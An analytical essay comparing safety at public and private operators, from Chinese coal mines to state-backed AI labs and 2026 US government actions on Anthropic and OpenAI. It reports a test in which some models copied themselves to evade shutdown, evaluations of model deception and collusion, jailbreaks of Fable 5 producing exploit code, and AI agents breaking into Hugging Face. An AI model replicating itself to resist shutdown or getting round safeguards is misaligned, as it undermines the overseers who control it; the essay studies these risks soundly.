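The largest gap is in China's coal mines, where state mines had the better safety record. China had three main kinds of mine: large "key" state mines, smaller state mines under local governments, and township and village mines, many of them owned by individuals. In the 1990s the township and village mines killed 4,000 to 5,000 miners a year. Their death rate per tonne of coal was almost ten times that of the state mines, according to Wang's *Regulating Death at Coalmines*.

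*Occupational Safety in China's Coal Mining Industry* finds a similar difference. After 1980, state mines typically had about two deaths per million tonnes, while the rate in other mines passed 12 in some years after the mid-1990s. In 2010 the rate was below one in state mines and 4.32 in the others.

Ownership explains only part of this, perhaps a small part. A mine owned by one person usually had fewer than ten workers, and a ventilation system costs far more per tonne in a mine that small than in one with thousands. Many small mines had no licence, and the government kept trying to close them, so their owners wanted to make their money quickly. Their managers often knew little about mining. Of 8,512 who took a qualification exam in 2002 and 2003, only 49 percent passed.

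Counting deaths per tonne also makes the small mines look worse. If a village mine without machines needs five times as many miners to dig a tonne of coal, it will have five times as many deaths per tonne even when each miner faces the same danger. Under-reporting makes the small mines look safer, because their owners often hid deaths with the help of local officials. Townships and villages owned some of these mines, so the comparison isn't purely between public and private owners.

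The history of the state mines is more informative because their funding changed while they remained under the same owner. In the early 1980s the government paid for safety equipment out of its budget, and deaths at key state mines fell from 2,183 in 1979 to 978 in 1990. This funding ended after 1988, and mines then had to pay for safety from a charge on each tonne of coal. In the 1990s they also lost subsidies and faced competition from the small mines. Between 1996 and 2000 they were supposed to spend 840 million yuan a year on preventing disasters such as gas explosions, but they spent only about 400 million, and deaths mostly stopped falling.

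Some state mines also handed control to managers on short contracts that rewarded profit. These managers had little reason to pay for equipment that would save lives after they left. Economic theory predicts such cost-cutting from private contractors, but it happened in mines the state still owned.

Some of the best statistical evidence that a political target can do as much damage as a commercial one comes from China's state coal mines, which didn't need to please investors. They had about 700 deaths a year in the early years of the People's Republic. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise the country rapidly, coal production doubled in 1959 and rose by another 37 percent in 1960, while deaths reached 5,098 and then 6,036. Wang thinks local governments had probably rushed to open hundreds of new mines with little thought for safety.

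A much milder version may have occurred in 2022, when Beijing asked mines to produce more to prevent power shortages. S&P Global (2023) reports that output reached a record 4.5 billion tonnes, while accidents rose by 85 percent to 168 and deaths by 38 percent to 245. A single year's increase could be chance, and these figures don't separate state mines from private ones. The death rate was still only about 0.05 per million tonnes, compared with 3.08 in 2004.

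That long decline is larger than the gap between state and village mines ever was. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, considers it almost impossible that false figures hide a lack of real improvement. Wright attributes some of the progress to economic development, changes in the labour market and a healthier coal industry, but thinks the state's commitment and policies were central to its speed and size. Yang, Krul and Sims (2022), in *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*, are more sceptical of the official story. Closing small mines accounts for some of the decline, so ownership has some relevance, but the government closed dangerous mines as a regulator.

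Local officials had resisted doing so. Poor counties relied on taxes from small mines to pay their staff, and some officials secretly sat on the mines' boards or took bribes. Officials went easy on private mines because punishing the mines would have hurt them too, and a regulator may go easy on a public utility for the same reason.

State mines also differed widely. *Occupational Safety in China's Coal Mining Industry* compares two in the city of Huaibei. The first had about four times as many employees as the second but recorded less than a quarter as many safety violations. It had no accidents between 2004 and 2009, while the second had several. The study credits the first mine's emphasis on safety in managing its staff, and says the second concentrated on controlling costs. Two mines are too few to rule out other causes, such as easier geology, but the type of owner can't explain the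 difference because it was the same for both.

### How much of this applies to AI

Researchers can count failures in all these industries. Water utilities take samples on a schedule, and British trains had more than 900 significant accidents in nine years. No comparable data exist for AI developers, and the failures that worry people most may never have happened.

Even railways have too few disasters to show precisely how privatisation affected safety. Evans expected 10.8 fatal train collisions and derailments in the first ten years after privatisation, with a standard error of about 5. An increase would have been statistically significant only if there had been roughly 21, almost twice the expected number, so a 50 percent rise could easily have gone unnoticed. A comparison of serious AI accidents would be much weaker, because there are only a handful of state-backed labs and no earlier trend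 to extend.

The public operators in these studies also weren't racing. A city's water utility has no commercial or foreign rival to beat, and its problems are old pipes and voters who don't want to pay for new ones. We can therefore use the American environmental data to infer how a public lab might behave when money is short and enforcement is weak, but hardly anything about the effects of national prestige. The Chinese production drives are a closer comparison, although the managers of a coal mine under orders to dig faster already know what can kill their workers, while a lab training a new kind of model may not know which test it most needs to run.

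The studies also don't cover many of the arrangements that governments use for AI. South Korea's subsidised teams, for example, may resemble the managers of China's state mines on short contracts more than they resemble a public water utility or an independent power producer. A team that could lose its computing power in six months has little reason to build a testing programme that will take three years to produce benefits.

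Ownership is a poor predictor of safety partly because differences in ownership usually come with other differences that affect safety. When Britain sold its railways, it also hired inspectors. Shutdowns became more expensive for the owners of American reactors after the reactors changed hands. China's large state-owned mines also had machinery and trained engineers. An AI lab's response to an inconvenient test would be easier to predict from whether its budget can absorb a delay, how soon its managers could lose their jobs, and whether an outside body can punish the lab without hurting itself.

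Monitoring violations are the easiest measure to apply to AI. Researchers can count them whether or not anyone has been hurt and however dangerous the water was. The AI equivalent is a test or system card that a developer promised but didn't deliver on time. Outsiders can count these for both state-backed and commercial labs, as long as the labs' promises are specific enough to check.

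## Safety testing and disclosure at state-backed AI developers

Several state-backed AI developers have published technical reports that describe how they tested their models. Outsiders can compare these tests with what the developers had promised, although most had promised little. The most complete records come from Switzerland, China and the United Arab Emirates.

### Switzerland's Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, all public institutions, released the AI model Apertus in September 2025. The two universities had announced in July that they would publish a model in late summer, so they had largely set their own deadline.

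The Swiss team was strictest about its training data. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI developers' crawlers to stay away. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they excluded sites that had opted out by January 2025, and removed those sites' pages even from collections made before the owners objected. A developer that follows such a rule has less data to train on than rivals that ignore it. The team accepted this disadvantage to keep its own standard, as the patience argument predicts, though the standard concerned consent rather than safety.

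The team also tried to stop the model from repeating its training texts word for word, which could expose private information or infringe copyright. During training, it excluded some words of each passage from what the model had to learn, so that the model would rarely learn a whole passage. To check the method, the team planted extracts from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and later gave the model the beginning of each extract to continue. On average, the model repeated these extracts no more closely than books that were not in its training data. It largely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 test passages, all from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which also appeared elsewhere in the training data in slightly different versions. Developers cannot add an experiment like this shortly before a launch, because the extracts have to be in the training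 data from the start.

The safety tests were lighter. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used public benchmarks for bias, toxic language and responses to harmful requests. They also checked by hand how the model handled subjects such as chemical and biological weapons and false medical information. They saw room for improvement but found no issue "that would have warranted the delay of the model release". This wording suggests they considered a delay possible, but outsiders can't easily check such a judgement without a published safety framework.

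The training data covered 1,811 languages, but the team's multilingual safety benchmark covered 12. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It matters because people can sometimes get around a model's refusals by translating a request.

The Apertus team also decided not to make the model resistant to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. Because anyone can download Apertus and retrain it to remove its refusals, the team left this protection to the organisations that deploy the model and advised them to test it further. This was not a cut corner under the definition used here, because the team's standards did not call for jailbreak resistance and its stated reason was unrelated to saving time. The decision still leaves people unprotected if a deployer ignores the advice.

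If safeguards can be removed so easily, a developer has to either keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or not release the model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues argue for the first option and point to their filters for opted-out sites, personal information and toxic text. None of those filters is designed to catch a technical article that would help someone make a weapon.

### Public and commercial models on the same test

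Hernández-Cano and colleagues also ran their safety tests on other developers' models. One of the tests, HarmBench, measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, including some jailbreaks. The table shows some of the results, and lower scores are better.

| Model | Main backer | HarmBench score |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | Saudi government | 7.0 |
| EuroLLM-22B | European Union | 8.0 |
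| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 10.6 |
| Salamandra-7B | Spanish government | 14.5 |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss public institutions | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | 38.8 |
| Teuken-7B | German government | 45.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Google | 49.4 |

Both groups have good and bad scores, so public money doesn't predict how well a model refuses. The Swiss team deserves some credit for publishing a comparison in which its own model did worse than most other models with open training data, since a company with a product to sell might have chosen a different test.

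A good score on a safety test doesn't always mean that a model is safe. A small model may score well because it can't write a useful answer to a harmful request.

South Korea's national contest gave safety very little weight, yet one of its teams made its model much better at refusing hostile prompts. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which 224 such prompts in Korean succeeded 12 percent of the time against the new model, compared with 59 percent against its predecessor. The rate rose to 34 percent when the new model reasoned at length before answering, a problem SK Telecom says it is still working on. The company designed the test itself, but the improvement suggests that a team can have reasons to work on safety other than its funder's scoring, which in SK Telecom's case may include its customers.

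### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the Chinese government supports, has published the most thorough tests for dangerous abilities of any state-backed lab. In July 2025 it released a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and applied it to 18 models.

The framework asks three questions about each danger: where someone is using the model, who or what might cause harm, and which ability would make the harm possible. A model that can write attack code is more worrying, for instance, if it also has internet access and a criminal is giving it instructions. From the answers, the lab works out two kinds of limit. A red line marks an outcome that it considers intolerable, and a yellow line is an early warning. Together they create three zones:

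- In the green zone, developers can release a model normally and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, they should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use it.
- In the red zone, they should suspend its development, its release or both.

These are if-then commitments like those in commercial labs' frameworks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reports tests in seven areas. Among other tasks, the lab had models break into practice servers, find mistakes in biological laboratory procedures and try to change people's opinions.

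| Area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models |
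| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, but newer models tended to score worse on safety for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. The lab also disclosed that its work on biological and chemical risks was unfinished.

The lab couldn't make anyone act on these results, because all 18 models came from other developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Thirteen of them were already free to download, so it was too late for the controlled release that the framework recommends for the yellow zone.

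### The February 2026 update

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated five of the seven areas. The 13 newer models they listed again all came from other developers. The models had only limited success in 17 harder scenarios added to the cyberattack tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues also found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects if as little as 1 to 5 percent of its additional training data was faulty.

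In the new self-replication test, a model ran an online service on a cluster of computers while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service. The model could escape the shutdowns only by setting up a separate copy of itself elsewhere on the cluster. Of 21 model variants, seven did this at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70 percent of attempts. But the instructions told the models to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service running, so a model that copied itself was arguably following its instructions. The test is therefore better evidence that some models can copy themselves than that they tend to do so unprompted. It also covered only older models, leaving out the 13 newer ones.

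Liu and colleagues also proposed defences. One trains a model to resist manipulation, which reduced the size of its opinion shifts by up to 62 percent. In another, one set of AI agents attacks a computer system while a second set repairs it, which raised the success rate of repairs by more than 30 percent. They published these methods for anyone to use, including the companies whose models they had tested, which is the kind of openness that supporters of public labs hope for.

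The update didn't return to biological and chemical risks, where the first report had been least certain. One obstacle Liu and colleagues name is a lack of thorough studies, in some areas, of whether people do better at a dangerous task with a model's help. They had to rely on benchmark scores instead. A deadline may also have contributed to the original gap. The lab stopped adding models on 10 July 2025 and published its framework alongside that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* But the question was still open seven months later, so the conference date can't have been the only obstacle.

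### The lab's own science model

Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports on competitors' models show that it has skilled testers. They don't show what it does when a test could delay one of its own releases, because testing a competitor's model carries no such risk. In this work, the laboratory is more like a government testing institute than a developer under pressure to release a model.

The lab also builds models, and a month after the update it published *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report on a very large open model for science that covers more than 100 specialised tasks in fields including chemistry and the life sciences. The model scored 48.8 on a set of tasks about molecules and proteins, compared with 34.6 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On a broader test of scientific reasoning, it scored 55.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.7.

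None of the 21 benchmarks in the main comparison in *Intern-S1-Pro* tests for dangerous abilities or refusal of harmful requests. The model's scientific scores don't show that it could help someone make a weapon, which takes much more than predicting a molecule's properties. But the lab could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the 18 models it tested in 2025, and by its own figures Intern-S1-Pro scored higher than all of them on a general knowledge test. If the lab applied the same caution to its own model, it would need a good reason to let anyone download it.

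The lab may have run such tests and reported them elsewhere. If it didn't, and if it means its framework to cover its own models, this is the most likely case on record of a state-backed lab cutting corners on safety. The motive would still be unknown. Large labs often have separate safety and model-building teams, and the model-building team may not have asked the safety team to test its models. The lab's reports also endorse the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. A developer that believed this would probably publish safety and capability results together.

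### The Emirates and the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists two from the United Arab Emirates, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42. The Technology Innovation Institute is a government research institute in Abu Dhabi that makes the Falcon models. G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology company whose shareholders include Microsoft and the emirate's investment fund Mubadala, so it is partly commercial. Both promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't reduce its risks enough, according to The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024).

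According to the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris. G42 (2025) announced its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before that summit opened. The framework set up a governance board to oversee risk assessments and safeguards, and committed the company to independent audits. G42 wrote it with help from METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. A political deadline can therefore also speed up safety work, if a safety document is due by then.

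G42 kept the part of its promise that is easiest to check. Outsiders know much less about whether its board would stop a profitable or prestigious model. The Technology Innovation Institute doesn't appear to have published a framework, though one may exist that hasn't attracted attention. Its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, told The National in 2024 that the institute believed firmly in trusted and secure AI and would keep its models open, a statement of values that included no threshold outsiders could check.

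The state-backed developers' record of one out of two is not obviously worse than the commercial record. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from at least ten of the 16 signatories, including G42. AI Frontiers called compliance "patchy" worldwide and found that none of the Chinese signatories had met their commitments. One of them, Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. In November 2026, some of its staff and Concordia AI produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers models that anyone can download. If Zhipu adopts it as its own policy, it will have met its commitment about 21 months late.

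Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a public university in Abu Dhabi, did not sign the Seoul commitments but has openly reported its models' faults. In September 2025 it released a reasoning system with G42. *K2-Think* (2025) gives the system 0.83 out of 1 for refusing high-risk requests and 0.72 for resisting jailbreaks. The system did well against obvious attacks but worse against indirect ones, and its developers saw "a need to thoroughly improve our publicly deployed reasoning system".

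The developers thought the safeguards needed substantial work, and the system was already in public use. A critic could reasonably call that hasty, but *K2-Think* doesn't describe anyone objecting to the release, and no published standard required a higher score. Commercial labs also release models that people can jailbreak. According to the report on a later MBZUAI model, *K2-V2* (2025), no model is completely robust. K2-V2's developers had trained it to resist jailbreaks, but more than half of the safety tests on which it scored below 0.8 were still jailbreak attacks.

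### Open data and tests for danger

Putting these developers next to OpenAI separates two things that people often call transparency.

| Developer | Safety tests of its own models | Framework for dangerous abilities | Data and training code | Sign of haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus team | Benchmarks and manual checks | None known | Code and data scripts released | None clear |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | None among the 21 benchmarks for Intern-S1-Pro | Yes, tried on other developers' models | Model released, data described | None clear |
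| G42 | Framework promises independent audits | Yes, since February 2025 | Some models released | None known |
| MBZUAI | Refusals and jailbreaks | None known | Released for K2-V2 | K2-Think in public use with a known weakness |
| OpenAI | Weapons, hacking and autonomy | Yes, but leaders can overrule its safety advisers | Neither, for its leading models | Under a week for some o3 testers |

Public labs mostly disclose more than commercial labs about how they train their models. Apertus comes with the scripts that prepare its training data, its training code and copies of the model from different stages of training. Researchers can use these to find out which websites the training data came from, or when in training an unwanted behavior appeared. OpenAI's customers can't do either with its leading models.

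The large commercial labs do better on dangerous abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most safety frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own. The report adds that frameworks differ in how often developers test and how much margin they leave before a threshold. Some commit a developer to deleting a dangerous model, and others only to pausing work on it.

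Publishing a model can't replace these tests. An outside expert may discover that the model gives real help with a pathogen, but by then the lab can't withdraw the model. A lab that publishes its models therefore has more reason to test them before release than one that keeps them on its own computers.

Testing can't replace openness. If OpenAI reports that a model passed its tests, outsiders without access to the model or its data have to trust the company about how hard the testers tried to find problems.

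### Why public labs test less for danger

Most public models are too weak to need the tests that OpenAI runs. Apertus-70B correctly answered 31 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with about 25 percent for random guessing and 60 percent for Meta's Llama model of the same size. An expert panel on biological weapons would have learned little from testing Apertus, so the team's lighter checks were probably proportionate. The same explanation does not apply to Intern-S1-Pro, which beat leading commercial models at several scientific tasks.

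Lack of money only partly explains the gaps in safety testing. The main training run for Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours, and a test like HarmBench needs a tiny fraction of that. Trials with human volunteers and specialists in weapons or hacking are much more expensive, and a university may not know whom to hire. But Shanghai AI Laboratory had enough money and expertise to test 18 models in seven areas, so it could presumably have tested one more.

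The two kinds of lab face different legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect copyright opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and so requires tests for severe dangers, only if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training Apertus took about 6.7 × 10²⁴, two-thirds of that threshold. Hernández-Cano and colleagues designed their data rules partly to comply with the Act, and their advisers included two people from Vischer, a Swiss law firm. The Apertus team was careful where it had legal duties, and much the same is true of OpenAI, which has more duties because its largest models need more computing power.

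Lower commercial pressure probably explains some of the Swiss and Emirati universities' openness. A company that published its training data would help its competitors and risk lawsuits, and one that published a poor safety score might lose a sale. The universities had less to lose, and they published results that made their models look bad.

It's much harder to say whether lower pressure would also make a state-backed lab hold back a dangerous model. No state-backed lab is widely known to have cancelled or postponed a release because a model failed a danger test, while OpenAI slowed one release and cancelled another after its tests in 2026. But OpenAI has had more dangerous models to stop. The Swiss team found nothing in its tests that it thought justified a delay. Shanghai AI Laboratory may have had to decide whether to delay Intern-S1-Pro, but outsiders don't know whether anyone there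 proposed waiting.

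## A single national AI project, and government orders to private labs

If a government took over the companies that build the most capable models, a state-backed lab would have to make decisions like OpenAI's in 2026. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

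The commission wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Those companies would still compete with each other while also competing in a national race, so this design could easily add to the pressure on both sides. Other proposals would merge American or Western labs, pooling their staff and chips under government control. The safety case for a merger is stronger.

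### What a merger could buy

A lab that stops to repair a dangerous model risks being overtaken by its nearest rival, which is often in the same country. Suppose the leading American lab is six months ahead of the best Chinese lab but only one month ahead of the next American one. If it stops for two months, the other American lab overtakes it. A merged project would have no American rival, so it could stop for up to six months before the Chinese lab caught up. Forethought adds that pooling computing power could lengthen the lead, which would let the project move quickly at first and slow down once its models became dangerous.

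| Situation | American lead over China | Delay the leader can afford |
|---|---|---|
| Separate American labs | 6 months | 1 month |
| One American project with pooled chips | 9 months | 9 months |
| China merges its labs too | 6 months | 6 months |
| China steals the American model | close to 0 | close to 0 |

The figures are invented, but they show how a merger could help even if China copied it. The American lead would return to six months, and the project could still use all of that time to be cautious.

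A related advantage, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, is that a single project could set one list of dangers that require a pause, without the risk that a less careful company would ignore the list and take the lead. The companies' own safety frameworks can't remove that risk, and some let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival has none.

Forethought replies that regulation could achieve much of the same benefit. If a law made every American lab pause at the same danger threshold, none would fall behind the others by pausing, and the government wouldn't have to merge the labs. But a law has to define the threshold in advance, and regulators have to catch labs that hide their results, whereas the head of a merged project could simply order a pause.

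### Why the lead might go unspent

A lead makes a project safer only if its leaders are willing to slow down and let the lead shrink. Forethought warned that a government that created the project to beat China would find that hard. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because it began as a race against Germany but didn't slow down when Germany surrendered in May 1945. American leaders wanted to test the bomb in time for the Potsdam conference with Stalin, and the project exploded its first one on 16 July, the day before the conference opened. The war with Japan gave them another reason to hurry, so the case shows only that losing the original rival wasn't enough to slow the project.

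The lead might also never appear. Forethought expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less inventive than several companies. China could respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal the American model or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would also be a much more tempting target. Forethought can't tell which effect would be larger.

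Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a more basic objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if this is true, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A government in a hurry would also be more likely to lose control of what it built, and if it did succeed, it might have more power than a democracy could restrain. Katzke and Futerman think both countries would be better off if they held back together, but that distrust stands in the way.

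Supporters of a national project can reply that trust needs evidence, and that a country that holds back without it could lose everything. They can also say that two governments with one project each could agree on a pause more easily than a dozen companies. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the United States to prepare for such an agreement by having a national laboratory develop ways to check compliance, such as looking for undeclared data centres from a distance or monitoring energy use for signs of secret training. This is a good idea with or without a merger, but it doesn't address the worry that announcing a national race is a poor way to start building trust.

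A national budget can make AI more dangerous even if nobody skips a test. Suppose safety researchers need three years to learn how to control a certain kind of AI, and companies would take four years to build it. If the budget halves the building time, the AI arrives a year before anyone knows how to control it. The government could spend part of the money on safety research, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race model, a subsidy improves safety when there are few competitors. But the politicians providing this budget would have asked for speed, so they might spend little of it on safety.

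A merger wouldn't end competition inside the project either. Several teams might want the same chips for the next large training run, and each would have a reason to make its model look ready. Forethought mentions this rivalry but doesn't estimate its size. Rivalry between teams should be easier to control than rivalry between companies, because one manager can impose the same tests on every team.

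Secrecy is harder to fix. Security measures that keep Chinese spies out of a project also keep out academics, journalists and independent testers, and there would no longer be competitors to look for faults. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company published a 37-page report. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). A military project would probably have classified both documents.

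Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though it says the answer is very unclear. Its main reason is that one project would concentrate too much power and make a coup easier. That objection is serious but has little bearing on whether the project's managers would cut safety corners. On that question, Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing between Western companies but probably increase it between the United States and China.

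In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Belfield thinks it could be safer and less adversarial than a project led by one state or by large technology companies. Several governments would have to agree before the partnership dropped a safety rule, and a minister in one country would have less control over the launch date. But China would still be outside the partnership, and a coalition that fears losing can also rush. If the United States supplied most of the chips, its allies might find it hard to refuse an American request to move faster.

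### Giving junior staff the power to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development. The paper uses expert interviews to work out how a centralised project could stay cautious, and focuses heavily on who can stop the work.

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run if they feared an extreme and imminent danger, by contacting a duty officer who would carry out the halt. The officer would have to stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the person who raised the alarm might have to write a justification for the project's compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior government official a few hours later. The board would decide when training could resume. The president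 could also order a halt, but only through the same duty officer, because the data centre would have no outside network connection.

Toyota's factories already work this way, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out. Anyone on the production line can pull a cord that stops it. A spy or an angry employee could keep stopping the project without good reason, but under the paper's proposal a junior employee could impose only a short pause, and longer ones would need more senior approval. A false alarm might then delay the project by about an hour, a small loss if a real alarm could prevent a disaster.

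The board would also have to approve the project's progress at several points:

- before training begins
- between the main training and the later stages that refine the model
- before staff use the model for their own research
- before the model gets access to more data, computers or other systems

At each point the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. More than a simple majority of the board would have to accept it. This would reverse the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch.

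The paper accepts that a project following this rule would probably have to pause, because nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for AI much more advanced than today's. A government that had promised to beat China would then have to break either the rule or its promise.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants Congress to make the board's decisions binding by law. During the Manhattan Project, a panel of four physicists could only advise the committee that considered how to use the bomb. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites, is closer to the board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from the same party. But the energy department can reject that board's recommendations, so Hastings-Woodhouse would give the AI board stronger powers, like those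 of the commission that regulates nuclear power plants.

The project would also need people to tell the board what was going wrong. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage but have no say in whether to proceed, so it would have less reason to understate the risk. A special inspector general could audit the safety work. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command. Someone else could present their case to keep them anonymous, and they could also appeal.

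These rules are stricter than anything a commercial lab has adopted, but they are untested, and the president who wanted the project to win would appoint the board. Congress could pass a law protecting members from dismissal, but it could also change that law later. NASA's independent technical authority was meant to solve a similar problem, and the agency's administrator overruled it on a shuttle launch in 2006. Forethought asks what would stop a project that already had enormous power from ignoring its checks. A company that ignores a regulator can at least lose in court or lose customers.

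### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

A government can put pressure on a lab it doesn't own. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. When the company refused to drop these limits, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk", as Arab News reports in *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). A company with this label can lose business with other military contractors as well as with the Pentagon.

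The government was trying to remove a safeguard here. A respectable argument for its position is that elected officials and the law, not a private company, should decide how an army uses its tools. But the way the government enforces that position affects more than this one contract. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that keep such safeguards. Other labs could see that keeping a safeguard might lose them the government's goodwill.

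Anthropic faced the pressure directly and kept its limits. OpenAI said its own deal with the Pentagon contained similar restrictions. A state-owned lab would have found it much harder to refuse, because the customer making the demand would also have been its owner.

### Fable 5 goes offline

A few months later the government asked for more caution. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting AI developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other selected partners. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls the arrangement voluntary and says that nothing in that part of it authorises a compulsory licence. Thirty days would be a real addition to testing, since some testers of OpenAI's o3 reportedly had less than a week.

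Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It gave a few organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, so that they could find and fix software weaknesses. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no quick way to check users' nationality. Protect Democracy says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

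Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could write the same code. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also makes the model refuse harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got the model back the next day, as Bove reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

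This order added a safety check. It came from officials who had no stake in Anthropic's launch schedule, it stopped a profitable product within hours, and the product returned with a stronger safeguard. If Anthropic's account is right, though, the danger was small. The company also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and the government did not publish the evidence for its decision.

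The legal basis was shaky too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. For years, the department's published advice had been that using software over the internet was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued. A power to stop releases is less useful if a court may decide that it doesn't exist, and officials may hesitate to use it in a more dangerous case.

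The order could also discourage the search for faults. Amazon's researchers looked for faults, as safety testers should, and as a result a model was unavailable for more than two weeks. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the scrutiny because it had warned officials about Mythos's hacking abilities. A lab that expects to lose sales when it reports a danger has a reason to report dangers more vaguely. The order also cut off foreign employees, some of whom may have been working on the safeguards, and the government did not exempt Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 until 26 June.

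Only Anthropic's models were offline, so its rivals could win over its customers while it made repairs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the earlier Pentagon label made some people suspect the government was singling out Anthropic. An order to one company makes caution look like a punishment, unlike the FDA's vaccine rule, which applied to every company.

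### OpenAI's list of approved users

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, but released it only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the model hadn't reached the "critical" level for hacking in the company's own safety framework, so the government asked for more caution than the framework required. The Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026).

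This also added a check, and it was less disruptive because it came before the public release. OpenAI could keep testing the model while few people were able to misuse it. The company objected that the arrangement kept good tools from people who defend computer systems, and said it shouldn't become permanent. OpenAI had a commercial reason to object, but its point about defenders is fair. Limiting access also leaves fewer people who might notice a fault.

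Taken with the Pentagon dispute, the June decisions suggest that the American government doesn't push consistently for or against safety. It wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI and more limits on what foreigners and criminals could do with it. Both demands make sense for a government concerned about military strength, but they don't cover dangers outside that concern. Under Trump's order, for example, only hacking abilities determine which models need a review, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify.

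### Keeping models from British testers

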